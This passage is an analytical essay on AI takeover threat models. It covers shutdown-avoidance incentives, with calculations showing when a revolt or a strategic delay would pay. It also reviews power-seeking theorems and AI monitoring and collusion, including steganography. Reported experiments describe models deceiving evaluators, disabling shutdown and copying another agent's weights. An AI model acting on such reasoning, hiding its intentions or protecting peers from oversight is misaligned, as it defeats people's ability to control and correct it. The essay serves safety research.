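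Saklakov models an aligned AI as one with an enormous C, because it would count harming or disobeying people as a terrible loss in itself. Such an AI never attacks, but this is true by definition and doesn't show how to build one. He adds that if people can work out the AI's incentives and see that it would gain by attacking, they have a reason to shut it down first. He concludes that peace is stable only when an attack would leave the AI worse off.

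The model covers only one motive, escaping shutdown. If p is zero, the AI gains nothing by seizing control and loses a step's work. The formula leaves out other reasons to attack, such as wanting people's land or being able to double its output once in charge. The numbers also depend on the length of a step, which Saklakov does not specify. A 1% chance of shutdown per step gives the AI an expected life of a hundred steps, which is about three months if a step is a day and a century if it is a year.

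### If the attempt can fail

Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. The calculations that follow relax this assumption and are not in his paper.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability q, failure leaves the AI with nothing, and C is zero. When γ = 0.99, attacking is worth q × 99r. With p = 0.01, obedience is worth 50.25r, so attacking is better only if q is above about 51%. An AI that thought its chances were worse than even would do better to keep working.

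The break-even point moves a long way with the risk of shutdown:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of continuing to obey | Chance of success needed to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0r | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3r | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2r | 9% |

An AI that expects to be gone within ten steps has much less to lose from a failed revolt than one that expects to run for a long time. People's readiness to shut an AI down therefore gives it a reason to risk a revolt, even though that readiness also protects them. This suggests that announcing a model's retirement could be dangerous, if the model is of the kind that Saklakov describes.

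The same arithmetic applies to an AI that is certain to win but would work less well without people. If it expected to earn less than about 51% of its old reward after taking over, it would be better off obeying.

An AI whose chances of success are improving can also choose to wait. Suppose an attack would have a 60% chance of success now and a 90% chance in ten steps, again with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01. Attacking now is worth about 59r. Working obediently for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 82r, even allowing for the risk of shutdown. During those ten steps, its behaviour would look exactly like that of an AI that never meant to attack.

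### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Saklakov overstates the theorem he uses to support his model when he describes it as showing that almost any goal would lead an AI to avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted to settle whether people who fear power-seeking AI are merely projecting human psychology onto machines, as LeCun, Zador and Pinker believe. They studied an imaginary agent that moves between a limited number of states, collects a fixed reward in each, and always follows the best possible plan. By "power" they mean how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals.

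Suppose such an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off. There are 24 ways to assign the states rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The off state gets the 4 in six of them, and in the other eighteen the agent does best by staying on. With a hundred states, staying on would be best in 99% of the arrangements. The agent doesn't need a survival instinct for this to hold, because only one of the states is being off.

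Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. In suitably symmetrical environments, for any goal, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour keeping options open as favour giving them up. They applied this to the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost can do nothing more. Most ways of rewarding the player therefore favour staying alive, including ways unrelated to the usual score. The exceptions need not be rare, since in the example with four states, a quarter of the goals are best served by shutdown.

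The result counters the charge of anthropomorphism, because the interest in survival follows from arithmetic alone. It provides much less evidence about whether people would be harmed. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would gather resources at others' expense, and acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

Real systems are also not much like the agent in the proof. A trained network rarely finds the best possible plan, and reward may not be what it aims at. Natural selection rewarded people's ancestors for having children, but people want other things too. Turner wrote on his website, TurnTrout, that he now considers the focus on optimal plans "misleading as an alignment frame". His later paper with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the requirement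 that the agent's plan be the best possible. Its result holds if whoever produces the agent could have pointed the same decision-making process at many other goals.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published an analysis that was closer to real training. They considered all the goals that would have produced the right behaviour during training, and argued that an agent with one of those goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews this work but still treats it as an open question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

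Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He imagines engineers replacing the single off state with many idle states that differ only in how many sheep the AI counts. An agent that enters this set of states, which he calls Dreamland, can never leave. If there are nine idle states and three active ones, idleness is best for three quarters of the arrangements, so by the same reasoning most AIs will choose to stay idle. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would see no real difference between counting five sheep and counting six concedes that the number of states does not determine what an agent will do. The original argument also relied on that number.

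He adds that training shapes an AI's goals, so they are not picked at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but that doesn't mean a man who helps her only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because his upbringing pushed him in one direction. This is a serious objection to any argument that only counts possible goals, though it is less troubling for Christiano, who worries about the direction in which training pushes AI.

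### Modest goals and short horizons

Many goals seem too modest to bring an AI into conflict with people. A chess program running on a laptop has never tried to stop anyone from closing the lid, because it can only choose among legal chess moves. This reasoning is less reassuring for an agent that can write software and use the internet, since some of its possible actions affect the computers it runs on.

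An AI could also have a goal with an upper limit, such as making exactly 32 paperclips. Bostrom replies that the AI could never be certain it had made 32 good ones, so it might keep checking forever and gather more resources to do so. But by his own account, this happens only if checking sacrifices nothing else the AI cares about. Even a slight preference for saving electricity or leaving people alone would eventually outweigh the value of another inspection. A limited goal combined with a small penalty for effort is therefore much safer than a limited goal alone.

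In another post on TurnTrout, Turner replies by extending his results to satisficers, agents that accept any outcome that is good enough. For example, if buying wire and stealing a factory would both produce 32 paperclips, an AI whose only goal is to make 32 has no reason to avoid the theft.

Short horizons offer better protection, at least in Saklakov's model, where an AI that cares mainly about the next few steps has no use for a secure future. It might still resist shutdown on a small scale, since Russell's robot needs to keep running for ten minutes to fetch the coffee, but it would have little reason to spend years accumulating power. However, Saklakov concedes that a short-sighted AI may be bad at the long tasks that companies want agents to do.

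### Goals that limit the means

Thorstad mainly objects that believers in instrumental convergence conflate several claims: that power would be useful to an AI, that the AI would pursue it, and that the AI would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people seek money in moderation, and very few seek to rule the world. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

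In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory and finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance and that preserve its desires. But wanting to keep options open need not lead to conquest. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might itself close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

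Omohundro would not dispute the point about the bank. His chess robot is dangerous because its only goal is to win, and he proposes building concern for others into an AI's goals and backing it up with laws, as human societies do. Thorstad and Omohundro therefore agree on what a far-sighted AI without such concern would have reason to do, but they disagree about how likely anyone is to build one.

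An AI that cared about people might still harm them if it cared too little. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. It behaves well as long as this helps it calculate more digits, and turns on people as soon as it expects to calculate more without them. An AI that also gave some weight to people's lives would turn on them later or never, depending on how much weight it gave them and how much it stood to gain.

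Russell suggests building an AI whose only goal is to fulfil human values, but which is uncertain exactly what those values are. If a person reached for its off switch, the AI would take this as a sign that it was about to do something wrong, so it would have a reason to leave the switch working. That reason would weaken as the AI became more confident that it knew better than the person, so Russell wants it never to be completely certain.

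Limits on means also have to cover the means a clever system would find. A firm rule against killing would forbid the roboticist's murder and the harvesting of human bodies, but it would not stop an AI from making itself indispensable, buying up what it needed and gradually leaving people with no decisions to make.

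## The view that harmful AIs would be a minority, held in check by the rest

Some people accept that an AI could acquire a dangerous goal but still expect no catastrophe, because it would have too many opponents. Omohundro's chess robot faces only a roboticist, but a world with advanced AI would probably contain millions of systems, built by many companies and working for many people, and any of them might get in the robot's way.

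Proponents of this view expect AI to resemble human society. Every large population includes a few murderers, but they don't take over, because most people are not like them and police forces exist to stop them. Likewise, proponents argue, most AI systems would be harmless, because few customers want harmful ones. A few would go wrong, but the others would be just as clever and far more numerous. Stories about an AI apocalypse tend to leave out the harmless AIs, perhaps because a plot in which some people die and the police then restore order is less exciting.

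In a January 2024 interview with TIME, Yann LeCun summed up the argument as "my good AI against your bad AI". If an AI behaved badly, he said, smarter and better AIs would take it down, "the same way we have police or armies". His interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one if anyone could download a powerful model, as LeCun wanted. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. When asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

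The argument holds only if AIs go wrong separately rather than all together. The harmless ones must also remain the majority, want to stop an attack, and be able to stop it in time.

### Brin's reciprocal accountability

David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, has worked out the idea in most detail. In his 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that setting powerful people against one another is the only method that has ever restrained them. Lawyers, companies and scientists expose the weaknesses in their rivals' work, under rules that limit cheating. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. He wants to extend it to AI because soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs lying or cheating.

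Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, thinks that relying on AIs to keep one another in check would fail with the kinds of AI people usually imagine, which he lists as a corporate slave, an ever-expanding blob and a single Skynet. Neither a blob that copies itself everywhere nor a Skynet has separate members that could accuse one another. He instead proposes distinct individuals of "relatively equal competitive strength".

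Each highly capable AI would keep a registered identity, which Brin calls its Soul Kernel and compares to a driving licence, in one piece of computer hardware. The AI could do most of its work elsewhere, but people and other AIs could check its kernel before dealing with it, and refuse to deal with any AI that lacked one. A less capable AI would need a registered one to vouch for it. AIs that exposed bad behaviour would earn more memory, processing power or physical resources. An AI that lost its kernel, for example after a court case, would have to find another trusted host or live as an outlaw.

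Brin prefers hardware because he expects clever AIs to forge any purely digital identity. One advantage of his scheme is that nobody has to list every forbidden act in advance. Another is that it might keep working after people can no longer follow what AIs are doing, because the AIs doing the monitoring would improve along with the ones they monitor. He admits he doesn't know whether it will work, but he thinks nothing else can.

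### A thousand AIs or a thousand copies

Suppose a thousand developers each build one AI, and each AI has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. About ten will be harmful. The number will almost always be between 1 and 20, and the chance that more than half are harmful is less than 1 in 10^700. This is the situation people have in mind when they compare AIs to citizens and police.

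Now suppose one developer trains a single model with a 1% chance of being harmful and runs a thousand copies of it. The expected number of harmful AIs is still ten, but either none of the copies will be harmful or all of them will be, including any the developer uses to monitor the others.

| | 1,000 separate AIs | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harmful AIs | 10 | 10 |
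| Chance that at least one is harmful | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance that most are harmful | practically zero | 1% |

The AI industry is closer to the right-hand column. Training a leading model costs a great deal and copying it costs very little, so a developer can spread the expense over millions of copies, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes. The paper's list of risks includes failures that many similar systems share.

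A handful of developers would be enough to make a harmful majority very unlikely if their models failed independently. If ten companies each ran a hundred copies of their own model, and each model had a separate 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of a harmful majority would be about one in five billion. But suppose there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a flaw in the methods or training text shared by all ten companies made every model harmful. The chance of a harmful majority would then be about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk would come from the shared flaw, and adding more companies that worked in the same way would not reduce it.

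Copies do not always act alike, since they get different instructions and work on different tasks. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances might affect a few copies at a time and leave the rest able to report it. The right-hand column is therefore an extreme case. But a monitor is safest when it comes from a different developer and has learned differently. So in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin asks for a diversity of "types, designs and minds".

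### When one harmful AI is enough

Diversity among AIs makes a harmful majority almost impossible, but it also makes at least one harmful AI almost certain. Whether diversity is good on balance depends on how much damage one AI could do before the others stopped it.

If each of a million independent AIs has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 63%. With ten million AIs, it would be 99.995%. If the AIs were all copies that would either cause a catastrophe together or not at all, the chance would stay at one in a million.

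If the other AIs stopped nine attempts out of ten, the 63% would fall to about 10%, and if they stopped 99 out of 100, it would fall to about 1%. The minority argument therefore requires policing that is imperfect but much better than people expect of the police, who usually arrive after the crime. American police fail to solve something like four murders in ten, and the country can survive that failure rate because no murderer can kill everyone.

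The defenders' chances also depend on the kind of attack. If ten AIs tried to seize power stations and factories by force, 990 AIs of equal strength should beat them. Numbers would help less against an engineered disease, because a single release could start an epidemic, and the defenders would then have to design a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. In computer security, attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. An attacker needs only one flaw, but defenders can search for flaws first and have the right to fix them.

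When TIME's interviewer raised this imbalance, LeCun cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that the models of the time made it no easier to plan a biological attack. He granted that future systems were "a different story". He hoped open research would speed up progress so much that the bad guys would always be behind. But being a year ahead does not protect anyone from an attack that is far easier to carry out than to stop.

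In his interview with Forlini, he blamed the Hugging Face hack on poor containment and gave his police force of good AIs no role in preventing such incidents.

### Why harmless AIs would take people's side

An AI that would not attack people might still do nothing if another AI attacked them, just as a man who would never rob a bank might cross the street to avoid a robbery. An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to risk its own plans to protect them.

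Brin (2026), in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, relies on rewards and self-interest to get AIs to keep harmful ones in check. He does not rely on the loyalty that some people expect from AIs as humanity's offspring, and he scorns attempts to teach AIs ethics because their training data contains countless examples of people behaving badly. Rewards would work as long as people controlled the memory and processing power that AIs wanted and could tell which AIs had earned them. A rogue AI with its own resources could also reward other AIs for ignoring what it did.

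The appeal to self-interest is stronger. An AI that seized everything would be taking from other AIs as well as from people. Suppose ten AIs each hold 8% of the world's resources and people hold the remaining 20%. If one AI tries to take everything, the other nine would each lose their 8%, so they have a reason to stop it even if they care nothing for people. But if all ten agree to divide the people's 20%, each gains two percentage points. Reciprocal accountability would therefore protect the AIs from one another, but it would protect people only if some of the AIs cared about them or still had something to gain from them.

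Human history includes cases of this kind. In the 1880s, no European power would have let a rival take the whole of Africa. But at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers met without any African representatives and agreed on rules for claiming African territory.

In an exchange recorded in Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI, objected to an earlier version of Brin's proposal. He said an AI might not care about an invitation to join society, because the human wish to belong evolved over millions of years of living in groups. The reply was that this was true, but that belonging to a civilisation brings such great advantages that AIs would have "no other rational choice". Those advantages are a good reason for an AI to want some sort of civilisation, but they don't show that it would have to include people.

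### Collusion and whistleblowers

An agreement among AIs to divide what belongs to people would be an extreme case of collusion, which Hammond and colleagues define as cooperation between AIs where people want them to compete. They discuss ordinary examples, such as keeping prices high in a market. They also discuss steganography, the hiding of secret messages in innocent-looking text, which an AI and its monitor could use to coordinate without a human reader noticing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) points out that copies of one model might bargain as a single party, so they may not need to negotiate with each other.

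*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts methods that people use against cartels. One resembles Brin's system of rewards. Suppose one AI notices that others are taking turns to win auctions, which would be very unlikely if they were really competing. It reports the pattern, an overseer checks the report, and the AI collects a bounty. Other AIs would stay out of the market and earn rewards only for detecting hidden coordination. Some would disturb the market to see whether the suspicious pattern survived.

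Such whistleblowers do not have to be right every time, because a fair risk of exposure may be enough to deter collusion. But someone has to check their reports. If a human checker can't follow the evidence, a dishonest AI could collect bounties for false accusations or get an honest rival punished. Another AI could check the reports, but then people would have to trust that AI.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing even when this breaks a duty of secrecy to the organisation they work for. This would help against an employer who used AI to commit a crime. But it requires an AI that will break a rule when it judges that the public good demands it, and people would regret building such an AI if its judgement turned out to be poor.

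### Experiments in which AIs judge other AIs

Researchers have begun to test what AI systems do when honest work would get another AI shut down. The results weaken the hope that AIs will police one another without being given a reason to.

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, placed eight leading models in a fictional company. In one task, a model had to mark another AI agent's answers, which deserved to fail. According to a company document, any agent that scored below a threshold would be shut down. In another task, the model had to delete files from a server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Nobody asked the model to protect the other agent in either task. The model had a record of its past dealings with the agent, which showed the agent to be trustworthy, unreliable or somewhere in between.

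All eight models protected another AI agent at least some of the time. They raised the agent's marks, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server, and they sometimes followed the rules only when they expected people to be watching. The rate reached 99% in the most extreme case. Models did more for agents with a good record, but they also protected some that had treated them badly.

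Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other agent. This matters because a Google DeepMind study had just traced much of the earlier evidence of AIs resisting their own shutdown to prompts that stressed the importance of finishing the task.

The eight models came from six companies, so the experiment is also evidence that models from different developers can share a fault.

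The researchers offered two explanations, "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like "AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). Solidarity would be much worse for people. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same tendency in most of the scenarios, although its rates for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. A further test replaced the AI agent whose work needed marking with a human employee who would lose their job if the mark was too low. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which gives some reason to prefer the first explanation.

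This result counts against the idea that AIs already favour their own kind, though the test never made a model choose between an AI and a person. But a model that covers up for every colleague would be no use for policing other AIs, even if it did so without favouring AIs. The behaviour also seems to have been deliberate. When one of the models, Kimi K2.5, broke the rules, it nearly always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification.

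The tendency may weaken as models improve. In one family of five models, the larger ones generally protected others less, though not at every step up in size. Longer reasoning made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective but Gemini 3 Flash more protective.

These experiments did not test Brin's system, in which rival AIs would have separate identities and something to gain from exposing each other. Nobody offered the models a reward for honest marking. A supplement to the team's follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, explains that the two agents had the same family name by default, so "Gemini Agent 1" would judge "Gemini Agent 2". Models did less for agents they had reason to distrust, which gives Brin's preference for rivalry a little support.

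The Hugging Face hack is evidence from outside the laboratory. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that OpenAI's agents set up a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another. The agents all belonged to the same company, so they were much more like copies of one another than like unrelated AIs.

### How a harmless majority could lose its place

A majority can shrink as some variants of AI spread and others disappear. Mohseni models this process in a paper mostly about what happens when AI stops needing people.

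In his model, each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant gives a share xₐ of its resources to humans and keeps 1 − xₐ. A harmful variant gives humans nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. Harmful variants therefore spread if the expected penalty, σq, is smaller than xₐ, the share that aligned variants give up. The penalty can be any loss, including losing customers or being retired by the developer.

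Suppose monitors catch half of all harmful variants and take 90% of the resources of those they catch, while aligned variants leave 10% of theirs to humans. Harmful variants then lose an average of 45% of their resources (0.5 × 0.9), compared with 10% for aligned variants, so the harmful ones die out.

This changes if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because harmful monitors report nobody. When a share z of the population is harmful, the chance of detection falls from its starting value q₀ to q₀(1 − z).

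| Harmful share of AIs | Chance of detection | Harmful variants keep | Aligned variants keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 78% | 11% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The tipping point is 1 − xₐ/(σq₀), which here is 1 − 0.1/0.45, or about 78%. Harmful variants die out if they start below that share and take over if they start above it.

The minority argument holds up well with a threshold of 78%, but the threshold depends on how often monitors catch harmful variants. If they catch only one in five at the start, the tipping point falls to 44%. If they catch one in ten, the expected penalty is 0.09, which is less than 0.1, so even a single harmful variant can spread. Mohseni expects detection to get harder as AIs become more capable, because they may have reason to hide what they can do.

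Generosity also lowers the threshold, because the more an AI gives away, the more a selfish competitor gains by keeping everything. If aligned variants left 40% of their resources to humans instead of 10%, the original monitors would keep harmful AIs in check only while fewer than about 11% of AIs were harmful. The model leaves out Brin's rewards, which would raise the threshold. If honest reporting earned aligned variants an extra 0.05 on average, the threshold in the original example would rise from 78% to about 89%.

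Any threshold is less reassuring because AIs can be copied. If one model did most of the world's AI work, a single faulty update could take harmful AIs past the tipping point in a day, without a gradual spread from 1% to 78%.

AI models own nothing today, and a model becomes common because customers pay for it and its developer runs more copies. This differs from Mohseni's main assumption, that variants which keep more resources spread faster. Mohseni allows for developers' choices by counting them as penalties, and compares such guided selection to domestication. As long as developers can recognise a harmful model and are willing to retire it, σ is close to 1 and the majority is fairly secure. Mohseni's assumption becomes more realistic if AIs hold property and pay for their own copies, and Brin's plan to reward them with memory and processing power is a step in that direction.

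Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. The chance of detection would then stay at 50% however common harmful AIs became, and with the original numbers harmful AIs would die out whatever their starting share. This recommendation is hard to combine with Brin's plan, which relies on watchers "made of the same stuff as the watched" because people are too slow. AIs from a different developer might be fast and different enough. Simpler devices, such as meters that record how much computing an AI uses, would at least not collude.

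## The comparison with children and their parents

Monitors and rival AIs would matter less if AI had no inclination to harm people. Some people expect AI to be peaceful because they see it as humanity's offspring. Children grow up, stop needing their parents and often become stronger than them, yet hardly any kill their parents. They argue that AI could likewise become independent without becoming violent.

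Some people conclude from this comparison only that one party can stop needing another without attacking it. Others draw the more ambitious conclusion that AI will act as if it owed something to the people who made it.

### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularised the comparison in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to overtake human intelligence and saw them as heirs to human culture, though not to human genes. People would live off the machines' work for a while. Then the machines would leave like grown children, and humanity, like an aged parent, would fade away. Moravec also thought people might join the machines by copying their minds into computers. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) counts him among the futurists who spread the dream of freeing the mind from the body.

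Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, took up the phrase in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He thinks people are mistaken to fear advanced AI as they would an alien invasion, because AIs are "literally our descendants". His argument depends on defining a gene very broadly, as any part of a person that shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Developers give AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a regard for law, because people want AIs that can share their world, and those AIs will pass the same tendencies on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson concludes that fighting AI would be an evolutionary error, because natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different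 ones.

An evolutionary error is not necessarily a mistake in any other sense. Couples who use contraception make such an error and have no reason to regret it. Human children are descendants too, and they would have to live alongside the AIs. A mother who loves all her children can still object if one of them seems likely to kill the others. Hanson's argument is also mostly about how people should feel towards AI, and it doesn't settle how AI would treat people.

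The version in online arguments leaves out the evolutionary theory. Its supporters say that a child who has become far cleverer than its parents would be unlikely to murder them and more likely to leave home. For an AI, that might mean exploring space.

### How often children kill their parents

The claim about human families is true. *Parricide in Australia* (Bricknell and Miles, 2025) records 429 cases over 35 years in which a son or daughter killed a parent, an average of 12 a year. That is 0.09 per 100,000 people a year, and about one in twenty of all homicides. At that rate, a person would have roughly one chance in 18,500 of dying this way over sixty years of adulthood. Kathleen Heide, a leading researcher on the subject, gave a similar share of homicides, 2–5%, in an article for Oxford University Press (2013).

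Mental illness is common among the offenders. Miles, Condry and Windsor (2022), in *Parricide, Mental Illness, and Parental Proximity*, studied 57 cases from one English police force and found that 74% of the offenders had a diagnosis, most often schizophrenia. Their average age was 37, and many had killed a parent who was looking after them. In the Australian records, a domestic argument came before 38% of the killings. Money and revenge were each the recorded motive in about 6%.

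Abuse matters most among the youngest offenders. *Patricide and overkill*, a review of the research, describes it as one of the main factors when juveniles kill their fathers. Estimates across all ages vary widely. Miles and colleagues found evidence of past abuse in 7% of their cases. They cite another study that found it in the histories of 42% of offenders, though it was the motive in only 11%. They suspect that police files omit much of the abuse.

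These findings support the modest conclusion, and even suggest that independence protects parents. The typical adult offender is unmarried, out of work and still living at home. But an AI would not live apart from people, at least at first, and would use the same land and electricity. A son who leaves home also needs no more food than his father, is not much stronger, and knows that the police will look for him if his father dies violently. The low murder rate reflects these facts as well as affection, and a superintelligence might share none of them. Even if AIs were as peaceful as human children, a million of them would include about fifty killers, and people would still depend on the others to stop them.

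### Where filial duty comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that AI would care for humans as people care for their parents in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Parents look after their young in nearly every species of mammal and bird, but grown offspring seldom look after their parents. Yudkowsky and Soares link human care for parents to cooperative breeding, in which grown offspring stay with the family and help to raise their relatives. Human children take many years to bring up, and grandparents can mind them and pass on what they know. Someone who kept an ageing mother alive therefore tended to have more surviving children, nephews and nieces. An AI has no children for humans to help raise, so this reason to care for parents does not apply to it.

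That explains why children help their parents, but the modest conclusion requires only that they don't kill them. A grown fox ignores its mother and doesn't harm her, but it would gain nothing from her death. Young black lace-weaver spiders do gain from their mother's death, and they eat her soon after hatching. They do so because she is the best food available, not because they hate her, which makes this a case of harm as a means. If offspring feel no duty to a parent, the parent's safety depends on whether they would gain anything by harming her.

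Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with something like a child's love for its parents could itself be dangerous. Natural selection "trained" humans to leave descendants, but people came to want things that usually went along with that, such as sex and sweet food. An AI trained to love its parents would probably end up, at best, wanting things that went along with such love. It might understand what people mean by duty to parents and still care about something else. It could keep people alive against their will, as if frozen in amber. Or it could stop them from having children, make the last generation fairly comfortable, and take the rest of the universe for itself.

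Human love for parents goes wrong in a similar way on a small scale. A son may move his mother into a care home she hates because he values her safety more than her freedom. She can complain to her daughter or consult a lawyer, whereas people might have nobody to appeal to against a superintelligence. The comparison with natural selection is less convincing as evidence of how likely such errors are, because natural selection cannot look ahead, while developers can notice that a model is too protective and retrain it. But they would find it harder to test whether a model wants to preserve people in amber, since no model yet has the power to do so.

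### What AI could learn from people

The best defence of the comparison is that AI can learn a sense of duty from people who already have one, without having to evolve it. Adopted children usually love the parents who raised them, although they are no more closely related to them than to strangers. But adopted children inherit human brains. Geoffrey Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub, and told CBS News that the cub's owner should worry unless "very sure that it's not going to want to kill you" when it grows up (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). A tiger raised kindly is still dangerous because of what it inherited.

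An AI inherits much less than a child or a tiger does. A language model begins as a network of random numbers, and training supplies both its education and whatever instincts it has. Its makers therefore have more influence over its character than any parent or tiger-keeper. They can choose what it reads, reward it for considerate behaviour and discard the versions that turn out badly.

The agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests showed that influencing an AI's goals is not the same as controlling them precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be related to human ones only in a "tangential, strange, and complicated way". Human culture also includes more than one model of how children treat their parents. In *King Lear*, Goneril turns her father out and Cordelia comes back for him.

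*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes that developers control a new AI as closely as parents control a newborn, then gradually give it more freedom as it matures. Parents can reasonably do this because they have years to watch a child and because billions of children have turned out well before. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so developers have no such record to rely on. A superintelligence with harmful goals would also have every reason to behave well until its developers loosened their control.

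### The child of a violent parent

Sceptics of the comparison offer a counter-example in which killing a parent seems almost reasonable. A father who often gets drunk is violently opposed to his child becoming a lawyer, and says he would rather the child were dead. One night, after the father's latest drunken rage, the child fears he has found the law book hidden under the bed, and a snowstorm makes it impossible to leave. Even a human jury might not convict the child for killing him first.

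The child represents an AI, and becoming a lawyer represents any goal that people do not share. The father's threats represent people's power to delete or retrain the AI, which, like the child in the storm, has nowhere else to go. The child need not hate its father, and would have been content if he had gone to bed.

Real cases support this to some extent. *State patients charged with parricide* cites research in which juveniles who attacked their fathers were usually responding to a threat. People might therefore make themselves safer by giving AIs less to fear, for example by storing retired models instead of deleting them, or by giving models a way to object to a task. These measures could help even if AIs feel nothing.

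If AIs have feelings, people may also owe them decent treatment. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the makers of conscious robots would be responsible for their welfare, much as parents are for their children's. According to MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), he quotes Frankenstein's creature, who promises to be "mild and docile" if his maker does his part.

Treating an AI decently would not remove every danger. People would have an excellent reason to stop an AI that wanted to cover their farmland with solar panels, whereas the drunken father has no good reason to forbid a legal career. Good treatment doesn't always protect human parents either. *Patricide and overkill* notes that some offenders see a harmless father as a threat because of a delusion, and an AI could be just as wrong about a well-meaning developer.

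### Succession without killing

The aged parents in Moravec's story fade away without anyone killing them. Humanity could disappear the same way if people chose over several centuries to have fewer children and leave more of the world to machines. A child can also take power by force and leave the parent alive, though few parents would take much comfort in being spared. In 1658 the Mughal prince Aurangzeb seized the throne from his father, Shah Jahan, and confined him in Agra Fort, where he lived for another seven years.

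Hanson wants people to let their artificial descendants choose what they become. He expects human values to change enormously even without AI, and thinks that people who fear future AIs more than future humans are "othering" the AIs, or treating them as enemies because they are different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this charge seriously in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, because people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones. But some differences are dangerous, and people are right to fear a neighbour who likes to murder.

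Hanson argues that training will fit AIs for the human economy, and Carlsmith thinks he concludes too quickly from this that their values will resemble human ones. A system could do an accountant's job perfectly without caring about anything an accountant cares about. Carlsmith also doubts that laws would keep protecting people once AIs held most of the hard power.

Carlsmith then grants, for the sake of argument, that human values would drift without AI until people today would find them horrifying, even after careful reflection. Hanson sees this as a reason not to single out AI. Carlsmith replies that anyone who cared about the future would then also have a reason to influence the values of future humans.

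Hanson points out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not control their values. But almost any beings would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence, including beings that wanted to create as much suffering as possible. Carlsmith therefore asks whether the Greeks themselves would have been glad, on reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. Hanson cannot easily say that the Greeks would have been glad on reflection, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values. Carlsmith's argument is stronger, though he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about one generation controlling the values of the next.

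Some people would accept human extinction if the AIs that replaced humanity had superior minds. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier estimates that they are few but occupy "stations of great influence". Their view is about which future would be best, and it doesn't reassure people who want to survive.

### Hinton's reversal: AI as the mother

According to Rogelberg, Hinton reversed the comparison at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, making AI the mother and humanity the baby. He said he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". The baby cannot outwit or overpower her, but she gets up when it cries because she cares about it. Hinton therefore wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate it.

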